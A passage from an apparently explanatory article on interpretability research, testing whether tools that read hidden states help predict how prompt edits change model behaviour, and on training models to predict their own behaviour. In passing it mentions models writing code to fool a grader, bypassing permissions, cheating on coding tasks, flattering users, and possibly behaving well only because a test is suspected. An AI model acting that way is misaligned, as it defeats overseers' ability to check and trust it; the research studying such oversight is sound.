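The results are given as AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the scores for Gemma 3 27B with three different predictors:

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
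| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and for the full set of Gemma claims. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and the number of token positions the predictor could examine. For Opus 4.8, the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and no value was distinguishable from zero. They also ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

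The predictor could read hidden states but not change them. The test did not allow steering or activation patching because they come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. The test therefore provides no evidence against activation patching.

### Why the tools didn't help

The tools influenced the predictor's verdicts. With the NLA, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the claims where the edit had an effect and on 10% of those where it didn't. More than four fifths of these changes were towards expecting no effect, so its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

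In one case the NLA helped. A user asked for a small model to build a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must respond in natural language. None of the NLA's descriptions distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would miss the point of the addition.

In another case it made the prediction worse. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, of whom xQc is one. The predictor inferred that Gemma had picked a celebrity and lowered its probability that changing the default would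 have an effect from 0.56 to 0.32. The descriptions may well have been accurate, since a hidden state at that name could encode that it belongs to a streamer, but they didn't show where Gemma had got the name.

Karvonen and colleagues think this is the general problem. The tools' output nearly always mentions both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever mentions that the detail caused the behaviour. They had Opus 4.8 check the NLA descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. It found an explicit statement of the causal link for three of them, or 0.6%. Checking every token in the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%. Indirect clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what was already in the transcript. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by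 0.001.

It isn't clear whether better tools could fix this. A hidden state might record that the parameters are called "max" and "min" and that the range is 2 to 9, but not that the names led to the range. Researchers would then have to find the link by examining the model's weights or tracing how information moves between its parts. Karvonen and colleagues consider it possible that the hidden states lack the link, but they may contain it and current tools may fail to detect it.

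The same kinds of tools have done better on models fine-tuned to hide something, such as a secret word. The secret word isn't in the prompt, so if it is "moon", a description that keeps mentioning the moon stands out. The causes CHIVE finds are mostly ordinary parts of the prompt, so a description that mentions them looks unremarkable.

One defence of these tools is that they generate hypotheses, which researchers then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence using four published NLA successes, including the cases of the model that unexpectedly replied in Russian and the one that ignored a rigged calculator. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training predates the NLA study, and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, the cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least six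 of ten attempts. The comparison may overstate how well the models guess, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers. Even so, it suggests that plausible hypotheses are easy to produce and that finding out which one is right is harder.

### How far the negative result extends

Anthropic uses such tools in the reports it publishes with new models, so the result matters in practice. In a post accompanying *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons why the tools might be more useful in these reports. First, most of the behaviours CHIVE finds are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation in the hidden states. Second, the reports often include claims about what a model believed, for example that it "viewed its permissions bypass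 as a legitimate strategy". Detecting such a belief can be valuable even if nobody knows what it caused.

However, many claims about beliefs imply a counterfactual. The claim about the permissions bypass is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed permissions if it had thought doing so was illegitimate. The post recommends treating such causal claims as only suggestive unless someone has tested them by changing the prompt or the hidden states.

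In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers says the test favours methods that rely on text, because it includes only behaviours that respond to prompt edits. Tools that read hidden states may be most useful where no good edit exists. For example, if a model declines to kill someone in a simulated scenario, developers may want to know whether it declined only because it suspected a test. To find out by editing the prompt, they would have to write a scenario in which the model believes it could really kill someone, which is very hard. The objection is reasonable, but nobody can check a tool's answers in such cases. Confidence in the tool therefore has to come from cases that can be checked, like CHIVE's, and the tool didn't help in those.

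### Training models to predict the effects of edits

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own transcripts along with a claim about an edit, and trained them to answer "yes" or "no". They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims from its investigations of itself. Self-investigation matters because developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to do the investigating.

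They then tested the models on planted hints, which were not in the training data. In one test, a user asks who is in the wrong in a personal conflict and gives their own opinion. In the other, a multiple-choice question comes with a cue, such as a professor's supposed answer. The model must say whether its answer would change without the hint. The hint had changed the answer in exactly half of the cases, so a model that always says "yes" or always says "no" would be right 50% of the time.

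| Target model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, reading the same transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice cue | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple-choice cue | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Accuracy improved in all four cases, though the larger model still rarely answered "yes". It recognised only 11% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer. The multiple-choice test is also easier than it looks, because a cue that made no difference often pointed to the correct option. Opus could therefore do fairly well just by identifying the correct options.

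Both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus's AUROC on CHIVE claims from new investigations. This included claims based on simulated conversations from a tool that tests models for harmful behaviour, a very different source from the training prompts.

The models don't seem to have learned to predict their own behaviour through introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but on a narrower task.

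*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a different design and reports a large advantage over outside models. It trains an added "observer" role in Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about the model's behaviour, partly using experiments generated with CHIVE's method. On tests such as detecting flattery and cheating on coding tasks, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models from other families, trained on the same data, scored 0.684 and 0.647. But an outside model without this training scored 0.828 from the transcripts alone, so lack of access to Qwen's hidden states can't fully explain the two trained outsiders' low scores. The observer also scored 0.904 before the CHIVE-style questions were added to its training, so its advantage doesn't contradict the null result on CHIVE's claims.

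Training on the written explanations worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two Qwen models to write a full report on a behaviour's causes, then asked them to explain their answers to the questions with hints. Qwen3.5-397B identified whether the hint was responsible in 68% of cases, up from 59%. Qwen3-8B didn't improve. After training, it named the user's opinion as the cause in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed its answer, but also in 82% of those where it hadn't.

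Five other models were also given the explanations and had to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped the weakest of these models but misled the strongest, which predicted better from the transcript alone, because the explanations contained specific predictions that were confident and often wrong. A model answering an open question has to find the cause among everything in the prompt, while a model answering a yes-or-no question has to judge a possible cause it is given.

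### From the edited words to the computation

An edit can show which part of the input mattered, but not which internal computation used it. The names "max" and "min" could cause Gemma's mistake in at least two ways. Gemma might work out the correct range internally and then replace it with one that fits the names, or it might never combine its correct steps into a range at all. The investigator's explanation was that the names override Gemma's mathematical reasoning, but both mechanisms would produce the same error rates for every edit in the table. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations describe behaviour, not internal computation.

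To tell the accounts apart, someone would have to look for the correct range in the hidden states, then patch states from the run with "a" and "b" into the original run. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, took this step for a different edit. They gave two small models descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong, with or without a sentence from the user suggesting that the writer was. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and a Gemma model's from 76.2% to 72.6%. Of 500 responses from each model, only 113 from DeepSeek and 4 from Gemma acknowledged the suggestion.

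To find where the suggestion had its effect, Im and colleagues kept a response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, so differences in sampling could not affect the comparison. They trained a small network to imitate the effect by editing hidden states, and used it to find the positions where editing mattered most. Many of these positions were in the closing question or at tokens with little meaning of their own, such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation.

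Patching the model's own hidden states at these positions recovered 16.2% of the difference in probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Patching the same number of random tokens had a much smaller effect, so these positions carry part of the suggestion's influence. But over 80% of the difference remains unexplained, and knowing the positions doesn't reveal what the model computes there.

### Edits that change several things at once

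It can even be unclear which part of the input mattered, because changing one fact in a text also changes its wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference between these rates is small enough to be chance, so most of what looks like gender bias could be sensitivity to any rewording.

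Some researchers recommend comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one that changes about as many tokens. In a reanalysis of an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests for effects of gender or writing style remained significant after this comparison. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

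CHIVE's threshold of 50 percentage points gives it some protection, because harmless rewording rarely has such a large effect. Trying several versions of an edit also helps. For example, the names "a" and "b" differ from "multiplier" and "offset" in length, meaning and how common they are in code, but neither pair suggests a range, and both nearly eliminate Gemma's mistake. The filter for edits that change several things is less reliable, because it relies on a language model to detect the extra changes.

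Edits written by a language model are especially likely to have side effects. A model asked to make a response sound more positive may also correct its grammar or alter its tone. *RATE* (2024) addresses this in a study of reward models, which score other models' responses. It has the language model rewrite the edited response to restore the original sentiment, then compares the two rewrites. Because both versions were rewritten by the model, side effects common to both should cancel out.

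Edits are harder to interpret when researchers want to know a model's motives. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson had the model Kimi K2.5 improve a company's funding pitch. The company's files showed that its main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. This rose to 88% when the recipient was the company's board and fell to 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Aditya and Gerson infer that Kimi cares about whether the recipient has money at stake. But changing the recipient also changes what the reader already knows and would expect from such an email, and these differences could affect the results too. Aditya and Gerson consider edits the most effective way to test a hypothesis, but warn that it is often hard to know what an edit has changed.

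Their experiments also show that testing one edit at a time can miss a cause. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the share of warnings from 65% to 35%. Other single edits, such as removing the legal concerns, lowered it by at most about 10 points. Making several of these edits together lowered it to about 3%. If a model has several sufficient reasons to do something, removing one may change little, as with redundant components in activation patching. CHIVE would count an edit with a 10-point effect as making no difference. Testing combinations would avoid this, but ten possible causes have 1,023 combinations, which would take more than 30,000 runs for a single behaviour at 30 responses each.
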